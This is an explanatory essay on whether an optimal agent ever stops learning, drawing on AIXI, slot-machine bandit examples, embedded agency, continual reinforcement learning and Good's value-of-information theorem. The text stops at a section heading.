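# Would a fully optimised agent stop learning? The limits of understanding and self-knowledge for agents that are part of their world

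## What would it mean for a fully optimised agent to stop learning?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in response to what it observes. Thermostats, chess programs and people are all agents. Most of the interesting ones start out ignorant of their surroundings and choose better with experience. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that studies such agents, score their choices with a number called the reward, which the agent collects over time. An agent's history is the full record of its actions and observations, and its policy is the rule that maps each possible history to the next action. A fully optimised agent is one whose policy scores at least as high as any other policy available to it, by a stated measure and in a stated world or range of worlds.

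Such an agent seems to have no use for learning. The point of learning is to choose better, a fully optimised agent cannot choose better, and so it may as well stop. Researchers often set up their problems with this reasoning already built in. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual goal as finding an optimal policy efficiently, after which learning can end. Their example is the game of Go: once an agent has mastered it, the job is done. (They go on to define a different class of problems, in which the best agents never stop learning.)

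In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) treat machine intelligence as a continuum with an endpoint, which they call Universal AI. The agent at this endpoint is a learning algorithm, not a finished system with all its questions answered. For this reason, they say it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure rather than with the trained model.

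The mistake in the short argument lies in the words "cannot choose better". The definition guarantees only that no other policy scores higher. The agent's policy may well include observing its surroundings, taking note of what it finds and acting differently afterwards. An agent that stopped doing those things would have a different policy, and quite possibly a worse one.

### Four ways to stop

"Stop learning" could mean at least four things:

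- The policy is fixed. No designer or training process is still looking for a better rule.
- The beliefs no longer change. Whatever the agent observes, the probabilities it gives to the various ways the world could be stay where they are.
- The agent no longer experiments, meaning that it takes no action for the sake of what the action would reveal.
- The agent no longer deliberates. It has stopped working out what follows from things it already knows.

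In ordinary life, one of these can stop while another continues. A commuter who settled on one route years ago no longer experiments with others, but still notices that the traffic is getting worse. A chess player who can see the whole board and knows all the rules still has a lot to think about, even with nothing left to observe.

The term "fixed policy" is ambiguous because engineers often use "policy" more narrowly, for a rule that maps the present situation to an action. The weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) can encode such a rule, and learning then means swapping one rule for another. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) defines a policy over whole histories, which makes the swapping part of the policy itself. Abel and colleagues formalise this by starting with a set of base policies, such as every possible setting of a network's weights,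 and adding a learning rule that picks one of them for each history. Together these give a single function from histories to actions, which is again a policy. In this sense, an agent's policy never changes during its life, however much it learns. When people call a policy fixed, they mean that the search for it has ended.

### A policy for two slot machines

Suppose a casino owner tosses a coin for each of two slot machines, A and B. The owner makes the machine generous on heads, paying out on three pulls in four, and stingy on tails, paying out on one pull in four. A player knows all this but did not see how the coins landed, and has three free pulls, each worth one token or nothing.

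The player's starting probabilities are the prior, which here gives each machine a one-half chance of being "generous". After every pull the player revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, a process called Bayesian updating. The player multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the result, then rescales so that the total is one. If A pays out on the first pull, "generous" gets 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 and "stingy" gets 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, which rescale to 3/4 and 1/4. A policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected reward under the agent's own prior. In this casino one can find such a policy by working backwards from the last pull, and it is short enough to write on a card.

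| Results so far | Chance that A is generous | Chance that B is generous | Next pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 | A (tie) |
| A won | 3/4 | 1/2 | A |
| A lost | 1/4 | 1/2 | B |
| A won, A won | 9/10 | 1/2 | A |
| A won, A lost | 1/2 | 1/2 | A (tie) |
| A lost, B won | 1/4 | 3/4 | B |
| A lost, B lost | 1/4 | 1/4 | A (tie) |

A player who follows the card wins 1.625 tokens on average. One who decides on all three pulls beforehand wins 1.5, and one who saw the coins land would win 1.875. Learning therefore gains a third of the extra tokens that full knowledge would, and no policy can gain more with three pulls.

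The last column was complete before the owner tossed anything, and nothing that happens at the machines will ever be a reason to revise it. The two middle columns change from line to line. The learning has hardly begun, even though the design is finished.

A player who follows the card still learns, although one could object that they are only reading off instructions someone else worked out. All the deliberation did take place in advance, and the player no longer needs to think. But the person who wrote the card did not know how the coins would fall, and the player's third pull depends on evidence about that. The player got this evidence from the history of play, so no amount of planning could have put it on the card.

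A small change to the casino gives the Bayes-optimal player a reason to experiment. If we replace B with a machine that everyone knows pays out 55% of the time, A looks slightly worse, since by the prior it pays out half the time. With three pulls left, the optimal player still tries A first, because a win would show that A is probably generous. This gives an expected 1.68 tokens, against 1.65 for staying with the known machine. With only two pulls left, trying A first would lower the expected total, so the optimal player stays with the known machine and never finds out what sort of machine A is. A fixed table can include this decision to stop experimenting.

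Statisticians call this kind of problem a two-armed bandit. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, traces it to a 1933 paper by the Yale biostatistician Thompson, who wanted early results to guide how experimenters treat later patients. It resisted analysis for so long that, according to a story Jacko repeats, Allied analysts in the Second World War suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. The problem is difficult because the table is so large. With twenty pulls, there are more than 360 billion possible histories at which the player has to choose. But the order of the results does not matter, so the player only needs to remember how often each machine has won and lost, which reduces the table to 8,855 entries.

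Neural networks can arrive at such a table by training. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with a working memory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, drawing new hidden settings for every episode of twenty steps. After training, with the weights fixed, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agent for each task. Their memory also resembled the optimal agent's running summary of the evidence. The researchers fitted a mapping from each to the other, and in almost all cases both mappings worked well. The learning within an episode therefore happens in the memory. These tasks were tiny, chosen because the exact optimum is known, so the results are weak evidence that large networks come as close on messier problems. But they do show that a system with frozen weights can learn, and even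 learn optimally.

The same distinction applies to agents built on language models. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts such an agent as learning if experience updates the model's weights, the stored state of the software around the model, or both. By this definition, a deployed agent can still learn through changes to that stored state when the model's weights are frozen.

### What programs can and cannot work out

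A casino with two coins is a very small world, but claims about an endpoint of intelligence concern agents that might encounter any world. Stating these claims requires a little theory of computation.

A program is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can carry out without judgement. A function is computable if some program, given any input, eventually stops with the right output. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) began with computable numbers, which he defined as those whose decimal digits can be calculated by finite means.

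Some programs halt and others run for ever. The halting problem is to find one program that correctly reports, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. No such program exists. If there were one, H, a programmer could use it to write another program, Q. Q takes any program P as its input and uses H to check whether P would halt when given its own text. If H returns "yes", Q loops for ever, and if H returns "no", Q halts. When Q is run on its own text, it therefore loops if H returns "yes, Q halts", and halts if H returns "no". H is wrong about Q in either case, which contradicts the assumption that H is correct for every program and input.

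A diagonal argument is a proof that builds a case to differ from every answer a given method can produce. Textbooks usually credit this one to Turing. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) found neither the term "halting problem" nor the proof in his 1936 paper, where the machines run for ever by design. Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Davis supplied the name in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since he developed the framework and proved some closely related results. They also quote the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who sees in the proof an old argument against perfect introspection, that if you could determine what you were going to do ten seconds from now, you could then do something else.

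Anyone can still end up with the right answer about whether a program halts by running it, guessing that it never halts, and changing the guess if it does. The guess changes at most once. But if the program runs for ever, the guesser can never be sure that the guess is final. A function is limit-computable if some procedure produces guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, whether or not anything signals that they have settled.

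The other notion needed is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. A million alternating zeros and ones have very low complexity, because "print 01 half a million times" is a short program. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the list itself. The exact figure depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates from one to the other.

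Kolmogorov complexity is not computable either. Suppose that a program of L bits could compute it for any string. With a few hundred extra bits, a programmer could turn this into a program that goes through all strings in order until it finds one with complexity above 2L + 1,000, then prints it. This is a contradiction, because the new program is far shorter than 2L + 1,000 bits and no program that short can print that string. One can still find ever shorter programs for a string, which lowers the estimate of its complexity towards the true value. As with halting, the estimate may already be right without anyone being able to know it.

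### AIXI

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of an ideal learner. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, meaning every program that could be producing its observations and rewards. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives its prior: an environment with Kolmogorov complexity K gets a weight proportional to 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes how AIXI discards programs that are inconsistent with its growing history, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward over those that remain, looking ahead through all the actions and observations that could follow. This is the same method as in the slot-machine card, with every computable world in place of the four possible casinos. No program could run AIXI. Leike and Hutter proved in *On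 the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that it is not even limit-computable, although a version that only has to come within a small margin of the best expected reward is.

Genewein and colleagues place AIXI at the endpoint of their continuum, and it is a good test of the four ways to stop. Its policy is fixed from the start, by definition, but its beliefs keep changing in response to evidence. It experiments when it expects the information to be worth gathering, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment. It never deliberates, because its definition assumes it already has all the consequences of every hypothesis.

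AIXI's optimality has two limits. First, AIXI is optimal on average, as judged by its own prior, so the choice of prior matters a great deal. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that, for any computable policy, some admissible prior makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a tiny amount. Such a prior gives very high probability to a world where any deviation leads to zero reward for ever after. "Fully optimised" therefore means little unless one specifies the measure. Second, the theory behind AIXI doesn't address forgetting. Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn new things, and preventing this is a large part of what engineers mean by continual learning. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) points out that the theory assumes a perfect Bayesian learner, so an optimality proof for AIXI doesn't help with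 this problem.

### Agents inside and outside their worlds

A more basic oddity is that AIXI is not part of any world it considers. It considers all computable worlds, but it is not itself computable. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain why this matters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing instead. He may try things out to learn which game it is, but he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei and AIXI dualistic, meaning that they exist outside their world and interact with it only through actions and observations.

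Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. No clean boundary separates her from it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything else in it. She can think about herself and change herself, and other parts of the world can change her too. She is also smaller than the world, so she cannot hold a full, detailed model of it, least of all one that includes a full model of herself. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like her embedded. People are embedded agents, and so is any AI system that runs on a physical computer.

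Emmy differs from Alexei in more than speed. Bayesian agents generally do well only if the true world is among their hypotheses, a condition known as realizability, and Emmy may not be able to fit even one complete hypothesis in her head. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that she has to reason in a way that does not fit the standard Bayesian framework, and they acknowledge that nobody had a full theory of how. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) has since made progress by extending the AIXI framework to agents that reason about worlds containing other universal agents. Genewein and colleagues cite it as addressing both AIXI's absence from its own hypotheses and its inability to consider others like itself.

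### Two kinds of not knowing

Alexei and Emmy also differ in what they can be ignorant of. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running an algorithm that an onlooker knows. The onlooker can still be unsure of the output in two ways. If the input depends on a coin toss that the onlooker did not see, the uncertainty is empirical, and somebody has to look because thinking can't reveal how the coin landed. If the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, the uncertainty is logical. The answer already follows from what the onlooker knows, so the onlooker can reduce this uncertainty by thinking.

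Bayesian updating can handle uncertainty about the coin but not about the digit. The laws of probability require that if one statement implies another, the implied statement is at least as probable. Suppose the digit is a 7. Since that is a mathematical truth, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must from the outset be as sure of the 7 as of 1 + 1 = 2. The slot-machine player, Alexei and AIXI all start with this certainty. They are ignorant only of empirical facts, so for them having nothing left to learn could only mean having nothing left to observe.

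Emmy is not in that position. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows the exact physics and starting conditions of its universe, and so has no empirical uncertainty, but can work out the consequences only very roughly. Such an agent could stop observing the world and still have most of its questions left to answer.

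## Are there worlds in which the best agent never stops learning?

The player at the slot machines had three pulls, so the learning had to end with the game. An agent can keep learning forever only in a world where it continues to have reasons to change what it does. Abel and colleagues try to define such worlds, and nearly all of their work is in specifying what it means to stop learning.

### Switching for ever

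Abel and colleagues treat an agent and its policy as the same thing, so the word "agent" covers both those that learn and those that don't. To tell the two kinds apart, they describe an agent's behaviour as a search through a set of base agents, from which its learning rule picks. They call this set a basis, and it can be any non-empty set of agents. For example, the base agents could be the possible settings of a neural network's weights, and the learning rule could be gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, which moves to a slightly different setting after each new piece of experience.

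An agent reaches the basis if, after some possible history, it stops searching and behaves like a single base agent for ever. An agent is a continual learning agent if it never reaches the basis and a learning rule can reproduce its behaviour by switching among base agents. A world, a measure of performance, a set of available agents and a basis together form a continual reinforcement learning problem if every best agent in the set is a continual learning agent.

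The search need not correspond to anything inside the agent. Abel and colleagues prove that one can describe any agent, in any world, as searching through a basis that does not contain it, and that infinitely many such bases exist. We can build one by numbering the possible histories. One base agent copies the original on even-numbered histories and does something else on odd-numbered ones, and another does the reverse. Neither is the original, but switching between them according to the history's number reproduces it exactly.

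### Ten hidden tasks

The main example is a small grid on which an agent moves around collecting rewards. Ten tasks share the grid, each with its own walls and rewarding squares. The task switches with probability 0.001 at each step, so a task lasts about 1,000 steps on average. The agent can see its position but not which task is active. Each base agent has a fixed table that gives a value to every action in every position. It takes the highest-valued action 85% of the time and a random one otherwise.

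Each task has its own best policy, so any table an agent settles on will be wrong after some later change of task, and an agent that can change tables will do better. Every best agent therefore keeps changing tables, which makes this a continual learning problem.

Abel and colleagues also ran two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that adjusts such a table from experience. After each action, it moves that action's value a fraction of the way towards a new estimate. This fraction is called the step size. One version kept the step size at 0.1, so less than 1% of an old value remained after 44 updates. The other gradually shrank it to zero, so the table eventually stopped changing. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward.

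Abel and colleagues rightly call this result unsurprising, because one of the learners was bound to stop learning in a world where that hurts performance. The best possible agent for this grid could know all ten tasks and the switch probability, and it would still have to work out repeatedly which task was on. There would be no reason to look for a better policy, but the agent's beliefs would keep changing. Q-learning with a constant step size is much cruder, since it overwrites what it knew about a task and has to relearn it when the task comes back.

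### A thermostat that never stops learning

Awkwardly, the definition can count a thermostat as a continual learning agent. If the basis has two members, one that always keeps a heater on and one that always keeps it off, the thermostat switches between them as the room cools and warms, and it never settles on either as long as the weather keeps varying. Heating a house is also a continual learning problem under this definition if performance means holding the room at 20 degrees.

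If we add a third member to the basis, the rule "on below 20 degrees, off otherwise", then the thermostat has been identical to that member since it was installed, so by the same definition its search was already over at that point.

Abel and colleagues prove that adding all the best agents to the basis turns nearly any continual learning problem into an ordinary one. The exception is a problem where this would leave no available agent outside the basis, which the definition does not allow. The world and everything the agents do in it stay the same.

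They reply with a conjecture that any definition of continual learning will rest on some arbitrary reference point, because learning and convergence must be defined relative to something. They also argue that the choice is not arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit how large a network anyone can build, and the training method limits how the network can move between settings. An engineer who wants to know whether a system has stopped learning will usually have an obvious basis to use.

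That is good enough for a lot of engineering, but there can be more than one obvious basis. Mikulik and colleagues' networks learned in their memory while their weights stayed fixed. These networks had stopped searching if the base agents are networks with memory, one for each setting of the weights, but they were still switching between base agents if those are rules that react only to the latest observation. Both choices of basis are sensible, and computing limits don't determine which one to use.

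Even once the basis is fixed, no program can determine for every agent whether it will settle. Abel and colleagues derive this from the halting problem. For any program, we can construct a world that displays the program's successive states as it runs, and an agent that reports "not yet" until it sees the program halt and "halted" ever after. If the basis contains only an agent that always reports "halted", the first agent reaches the basis exactly when the program halts, so a general test for settling would also solve the halting problem. Particular cases can still be easy. For example, if a designer sets the step size to zero after a million steps, the table will freeze.

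### Small agents in big worlds

If agents keep learning because of practical limits, then whether an agent can stop without doing worse may depend on its size. A larger agent might have room for a policy that covers every situation, while a smaller one has to keep replacing one partial policy with another.

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the big world hypothesis in 2024. Under this hypothesis, which Abel and Herrmann (2025) quote in *Beyond the Markov Property*, the agent in many decision problems is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. Sutton defends the idea in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sequoia Capital's interview with him and Javed. He thinks the world is obviously far more complex than any agent, because it contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on severe approximations.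 It does best with an approximation tuned to the part of the world it is in, and has to retune it when it moves to another part.

*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) adds that a world looks complex and changeable to an agent with limited computing resources. This can happen even if the world's laws never change. For example, an agent might have to predict tomorrow's weather in a climate with long wet spells, when it rains on 90% of days, and equally long dry spells, when it rains on 10%. The agent can remember only its current guess. If it always guesses "rain", it will be right half the time. If it changes its guess every day to match that day's weather, it will be right about 82% of the time. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, cite a similar 2007 result by Sutton and colleagues, that constant adjustment can beat convergence in an unchanging world when the agent cannot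 see everything that matters.

Size alone does not create a need for endless learning, though. An enormous world can have a very short description, like the million alternating zeros and ones of the last section, and a small agent could learn the pattern and then have nothing left to learn. A world can also be too hard to be worth learning about. Suppose a small agent earns a reward for each digit of pi it guesses correctly, but soon reaches digits it can't calculate. A perfect policy exists, but the agent can't carry it out, and as far as anyone knows the earlier digits don't give it a usable way to predict the later ones. It may as well guess "7" every time. Endless learning is useful only if recent experience continues to help the agent predict what comes next, and if the agent can't learn the whole pattern once and for all.

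### An agent simulated by its world

Researchers who study small agents in big worlds usually keep the agent small by setting an explicit limit, such as a cap on its memory. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object that such limits are ad hoc and get in the way of making agents larger. They instead put the agent inside the world, like Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, so it remains smaller than the world however much it grows.

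Their worlds are universal, meaning that they can simulate any program, and local, meaning that every small piece follows the same rule and depends only on its immediate surroundings. Conway's Game of Life is an example. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells, where each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. People have built a universal computer in it. Predicting a cell one step ahead requires knowing a block of nine cells. Predicting it two steps ahead requires a block of 25, and the block keeps growing with each further step.

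An agent in such a world is a finite patch of cells. Some cells hold its input, some its output and the rest its internal state, and the world's rule updates them. If the input cells include everything outside that can affect the internal state during one update, the patch is equivalent to a policy with memory, acting in a world it sees only in part. The patch's size also limits what it can do. Ten two-coloured cells have 1,024 possible states, so with constant input they must start repeating within 1,024 steps and cannot produce any pattern with a longer cycle.

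Lewandowski and colleagues also propose something for the agent to maximise, which they call interactivity. Write K(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x, and K(x | y) for the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. The agent's behaviour at each step is its input together with its output. Its interactivity over the next T steps is then:

interactivity = K(next T steps of behaviour) − K(next T steps of behaviour | past behaviour)

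An agent that repeats one action forever scores close to zero, because a short program can print its future even without being given its past. An agent that acts on coin tosses also scores close to zero, because knowing its past doesn't shorten the program. An agent scores well only if printing its future takes a long program without its past and a much shorter one with it. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest that the score measures a capability for continual adaptation, though they call this speculative.

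An agent can score high without learning anything. Suppose it stores a random string of a million bits and plays it over and over. After the first pass, printing the next one from scratch takes about a million bits, while copying it from the past takes very few. The agent therefore scores about a million, close to the most its storage allows.

Their first theorem places the highest interactivity an agent can achieve between a fixed fraction of its capacity and its full capacity, give or take a constant. For the lower bound, they describe an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to simulate a smaller agent, trying every possible future and picking the best. A larger agent can therefore always do better. The upper bound assumes that the agent generates its own behaviour, so the behaviour cannot be more complex than the agent. This assumption is reasonable for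 an agent that observes only its own actions. But the definition also counts inputs as behaviour, so a tiny agent watching another agent play a million-bit recording would score as highly as the agent playing it.

### An objective that rewards learning

Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, Lewandowski and colleagues use prediction error in the version they can run. The agent has a predictor of its own future behaviour. They simulate the agent's next few steps and score two copies of the predictor on them, one frozen and one that learns as it goes. The agent's interactivity is now:

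interactivity = (total squared error of the frozen copy) − (total squared error of the learning copy)

It scores well by finding things to do that it can't predict yet but can quickly learn to predict.

Theorem 2 states that an agent maximising this score is limited by its finite capacity and is suboptimal if it stops learning. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* had called for these two properties in a test environment for continual learning. Together they seem to prove that an agent inside its world can never finish learning.

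The proof shows much less than that. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that if the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the difference between their errors is zero. This follows from how they defined the score. Similarly, a tutor paid by the improvement in a pupil's marks earns nothing once the pupil stops improving, however good the pupil already is.

The other half of the proof concerns an agent whose predictor keeps learning but whose policy is frozen. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that a frozen policy produces a regular sequence of actions, so the predictor could converge on it and have nothing left to learn. This argument is stronger than the first, but it shows only that the predictor could converge. Their experiments use a linear predictor, which can represent only simple relationships. If a fixed policy is too complicated for any linear predictor to capture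 as a whole, the predictor might never stop adjusting.

They also give an argument for the original measure, in which an agent has stopped learning only if its internal state never changes again. Such an agent has no working memory. By this standard, the agent with the million-bit recording is still learning, because it has to keep track of its place in the recording.

Lewandowski and colleagues have written down an objective for which endless learning is optimal for an agent of any finite size. Being embedded limits an agent's capacity, but the need to keep learning comes from the objective, so an embedded agent with a different goal may not have to. For example, somebody could build a perfect player of noughts and crosses in the Game of Life. It would be as embedded as any other agent there and have nothing left to learn about its game.

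Interactivity may be more useful as a test. An agent that sees only its own actions can create an endless supply of new problems for itself, so researchers don't need to build a changing environment to check whether a learning method keeps up. In the experiments, each action was a list of 1,000 numbers, and the policy was a network that turned the last action into the next. Some of the networks used ReLU, a standard operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and lets a network represent complicated functions. Others were deep linear networks, which omit it. Apart from a final rescaling, which all the networks had, deep linear networks can represent only linear functions, however many layers they have.

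The simpler deep linear networks kept up their interactivity, producing actions in a slowly changing wave, and adding layers raised their scores considerably. The ReLU networks collapsed, and their actions lost any predictable structure. Lewandowski and colleagues connect this collapse with loss of plasticity, the tendency of neural networks to become worse at learning new things after long training. But they acknowledge that unstable training could also explain it, because their method passes corrections back through ten steps of up to four layers each, as if the network were forty layers deep. The experiment is weak evidence about nonlinear networks in general, but it shows that an agent can fail to keep learning even when it is rewarded only for learning.

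### Learning after deployment

Most reinforcement learning systems stop learning when their developers deploy them. AlphaGo, for instance, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with a fixed policy. Behdin and colleagues argue that deployed systems should usually keep learning. Their claim covers what they call measurable deployment, where the agent lacks the capacity or resources to find an optimal policy but still receives a reward signal after release. They make an exception for problems an agent can master completely, such as checkers. Researchers solved checkers in 2007, and further learning would not raise their program's win rate.

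They argue that because no policy within reach is optimal, the best agent never stops learning, but the agent guessing digits of pi is a counterexample. They also need the world to change in ways the agent can follow, and they give plenty of reasons to expect this. A recommendation system changes its users' tastes, machinery wears out, owners change their minds about what they want, and eventually the agent encounters something that wasn't in its training data.

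They point to two commercial successes. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day and goes through a cycle of release and data collection every two hours or less. It came to show 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that uses live results to update how it matches drivers to riders, and Lyft credits it with over $30 million in extra revenue a year. Neither result isolates the value of never stopping, because a system that learned from the same customers for a few months and then stopped learning might have captured much of the gain.

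Safety is an obvious objection to continual learning, since testers can examine a fixed policy thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues rightly reply that a fixed policy can become unsafe as the world changes, but a policy that keeps changing can drift away from what the testers approved even if the world stays still. Lyft's own engineers wrote that it is difficult to trust an algorithm that can update itself. Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring, with a fallback policy in case the learner misbehaves.

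The researchers got a cleaner comparison from a simulated pendulum than from the commercial cases. The agent had to swing a rod upright and keep it there. It learned throughout a single run of 250,000 steps, and every 30,000 steps the researchers saved a copy of its policy and tested that copy without further learning. With an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the agent that was still learning. When the joint gradually rusted, the copies no longer pushed hard enough and fell behind, while the learning agent kept up. The trend was the same across 30 runs.

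But the choice of basis matters here too. The frozen copies saw only the rod's position and speed, with no memory of how it had responded to earlier pushes. A fixed policy with memory could in principle estimate the friction from those responses and push harder, without changing its weights. Behdin and colleagues accept that a language model's context, the text it has in view, might serve as this kind of memory. They leave open whether a finite context is enough over a long deployment, when the agent has to explore and work out which of its past actions earned a reward.

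## When does an optimal agent stop learning while still ignorant?

The frozen pendulum policies fell behind because the joint was rusting. In a world that never changes, an agent could in principle learn everything that matters and then stop without losing anything. But the best agent often stops long before that, with questions still unanswered, because it would lose more by finding the answers than it would be likely to gain from them.

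### When information is free

In a three-page note published in 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that a Bayesian agent never lowers its expected utility by making a free observation before it chooses. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, such as the tokens in the casino. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds that several people had reached similar conclusions earlier. Frank Ramsey proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

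The proof is short. Suppose the agent has to choose one act from a list, and can first make an observation that has several possible results. For each act and result, let f be the probability of the result multiplied by the expected utility of the act given that result. Then:

value of choosing now = the largest total any single act gets when f is added up over all results

value of looking first = the largest f for each result, added up over all results

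An agent that looks before choosing can pick the best act for each result, while one that chooses now must settle on a single act for all of them. The agent that looks could still pick that same act every time, so on average it can't do worse. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare it to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income. If the government can choose the best tax scheme for each state separately, the total will be at least as high as under any single national scheme. Looking first is strictly better unless one act is best under every result that could occur.

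For example, suppose a player must commit to one of two machines. The safe one pays 0.4 tokens per pull. The risky one is equally likely to be good, paying an average of 1 token per pull, or bad, paying nothing. Without more information, the player takes the risky machine and expects 0.5 tokens per pull. If an inspector first reveals whether the risky machine is good, the player can choose the better machine and expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. The inspection is therefore worth 0.2 tokens per pull, and the player should pay no more than that for it.

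### Exceptions to Good's theorem

Even when an observation is free, the theorem also requires that it not change the agent's options. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure, which uses it up. In Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography could first look up the villain for free, but that would spoil the novel. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the guarantee also fails in strategic settings, where an agent's act can alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about.

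The agent must also be sure that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. Ahmed and Salow describe a case where this is not enough, because the agent doesn't know exactly what its own evidence is. An unmarked clock has a single hand, which points in one of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance reveals the position only to within one step either way. A bet on "odd" costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins, and so does a bet on "even". Without a glance, neither is worth buying. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so "even" now looks like a good bet, but it loses. The same happens at every position, so anyone who glances first is certain to buy a losing bet.

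The bettor could avoid this by working out that the hand must be in the middle of the remaining range. But that requires knowing exactly which range the glance left open, and Ahmed and Salow assume that people can't always tell. They acknowledge that philosophers dispute this assumption. If Ahmed and Salow are right, Good's theorem is reliable for an agent that always knows what it has observed, but less reliable for one that is unsure of its own state.

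### Giving up on a good machine

None of these exceptions affects a player at a slot machine, but the cost of looking does, because the player can usually learn about a machine only by pulling its lever.

Suppose there is no longer an inspector, and the player can switch between the two machines at any time and play for ever. The safe machine still pays 0.4 tokens per pull. The risky one, if good, pays 10 tokens with probability 0.1 on each pull, and if bad it never pays. The player starts with a probability of 0.5 that it is good, and has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that each pull of delay cuts the value of a token by 10%. A good risky machine pays an average of one token per pull, so playing it for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 tokens now. Playing the safe machine for ever is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 tokens.

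A single win would prove that the risky machine is good, and the player would then stay with it for ever. The difficult question is how many losses to put up with. Let p be the current probability that the machine is good. If the player pulls it once more, and goes back to the safe machine after a loss, the expected total is:

p + 0.9 × [0.1p × 10 + (1 − 0.1p) × 4] = 3.6 + 1.54p

The first p is the expected payout of the pull. The part in brackets is the value of what follows, which is 10 tokens after a win and 4 after a loss. Going straight to the safe machine is worth 4, so the two choices are equal when 3.6 + 1.54p = 4, which gives p ≈ 0.26. If p is lower than that, the player should stop. Planning a longer trial wouldn't help, because each loss lowers p and makes the next pull worth less.

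Each loss multiplies the odds that the risky machine is good by 0.9. After nine losses in a row p is 0.279, and after ten it is 0.259, just below the stopping point, so the player moves to the safe machine. Playing the safe machine gives no information about the risky one, so p stays at 0.259 and the player never goes back. A good machine loses ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, so about 35% of optimal players with a good machine would abandon it for ever.

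A player who cared only about the next pull would leave after four losses, when the risky machine's expected payout first drops below 0.4. These players make the other six pulls as experiments, giving up some immediate reward for what they might learn. Their policy is worth about 5.33 tokens, compared with 4 for never trying the risky machine and 5 for never leaving it. A player who knew from the start which kind of machine it was would expect 7.

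After the tenth loss, a free report from the inspector would still be worth about 1.55 tokens to the player, since there is a 26% chance of gaining 6. But the player can only learn one pull at a time, and the next pull would give up an expected 0.1415 tokens of immediate reward for information worth 0.1396. The player therefore stops learning, knowing that this is optimal and that there is a one-in-four chance of having left the better machine.

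A more patient player makes the mistake less often:

| Discount factor | Belief at which the player stops | Losses in a row before stopping | Chance of abandoning a good machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 5 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 10 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.058 | 27 | 5.8% |
| 0.999 | 0.0066 | 48 | 0.6% |

The chance never reaches zero while the player discounts the future at all.

### Incomplete learning

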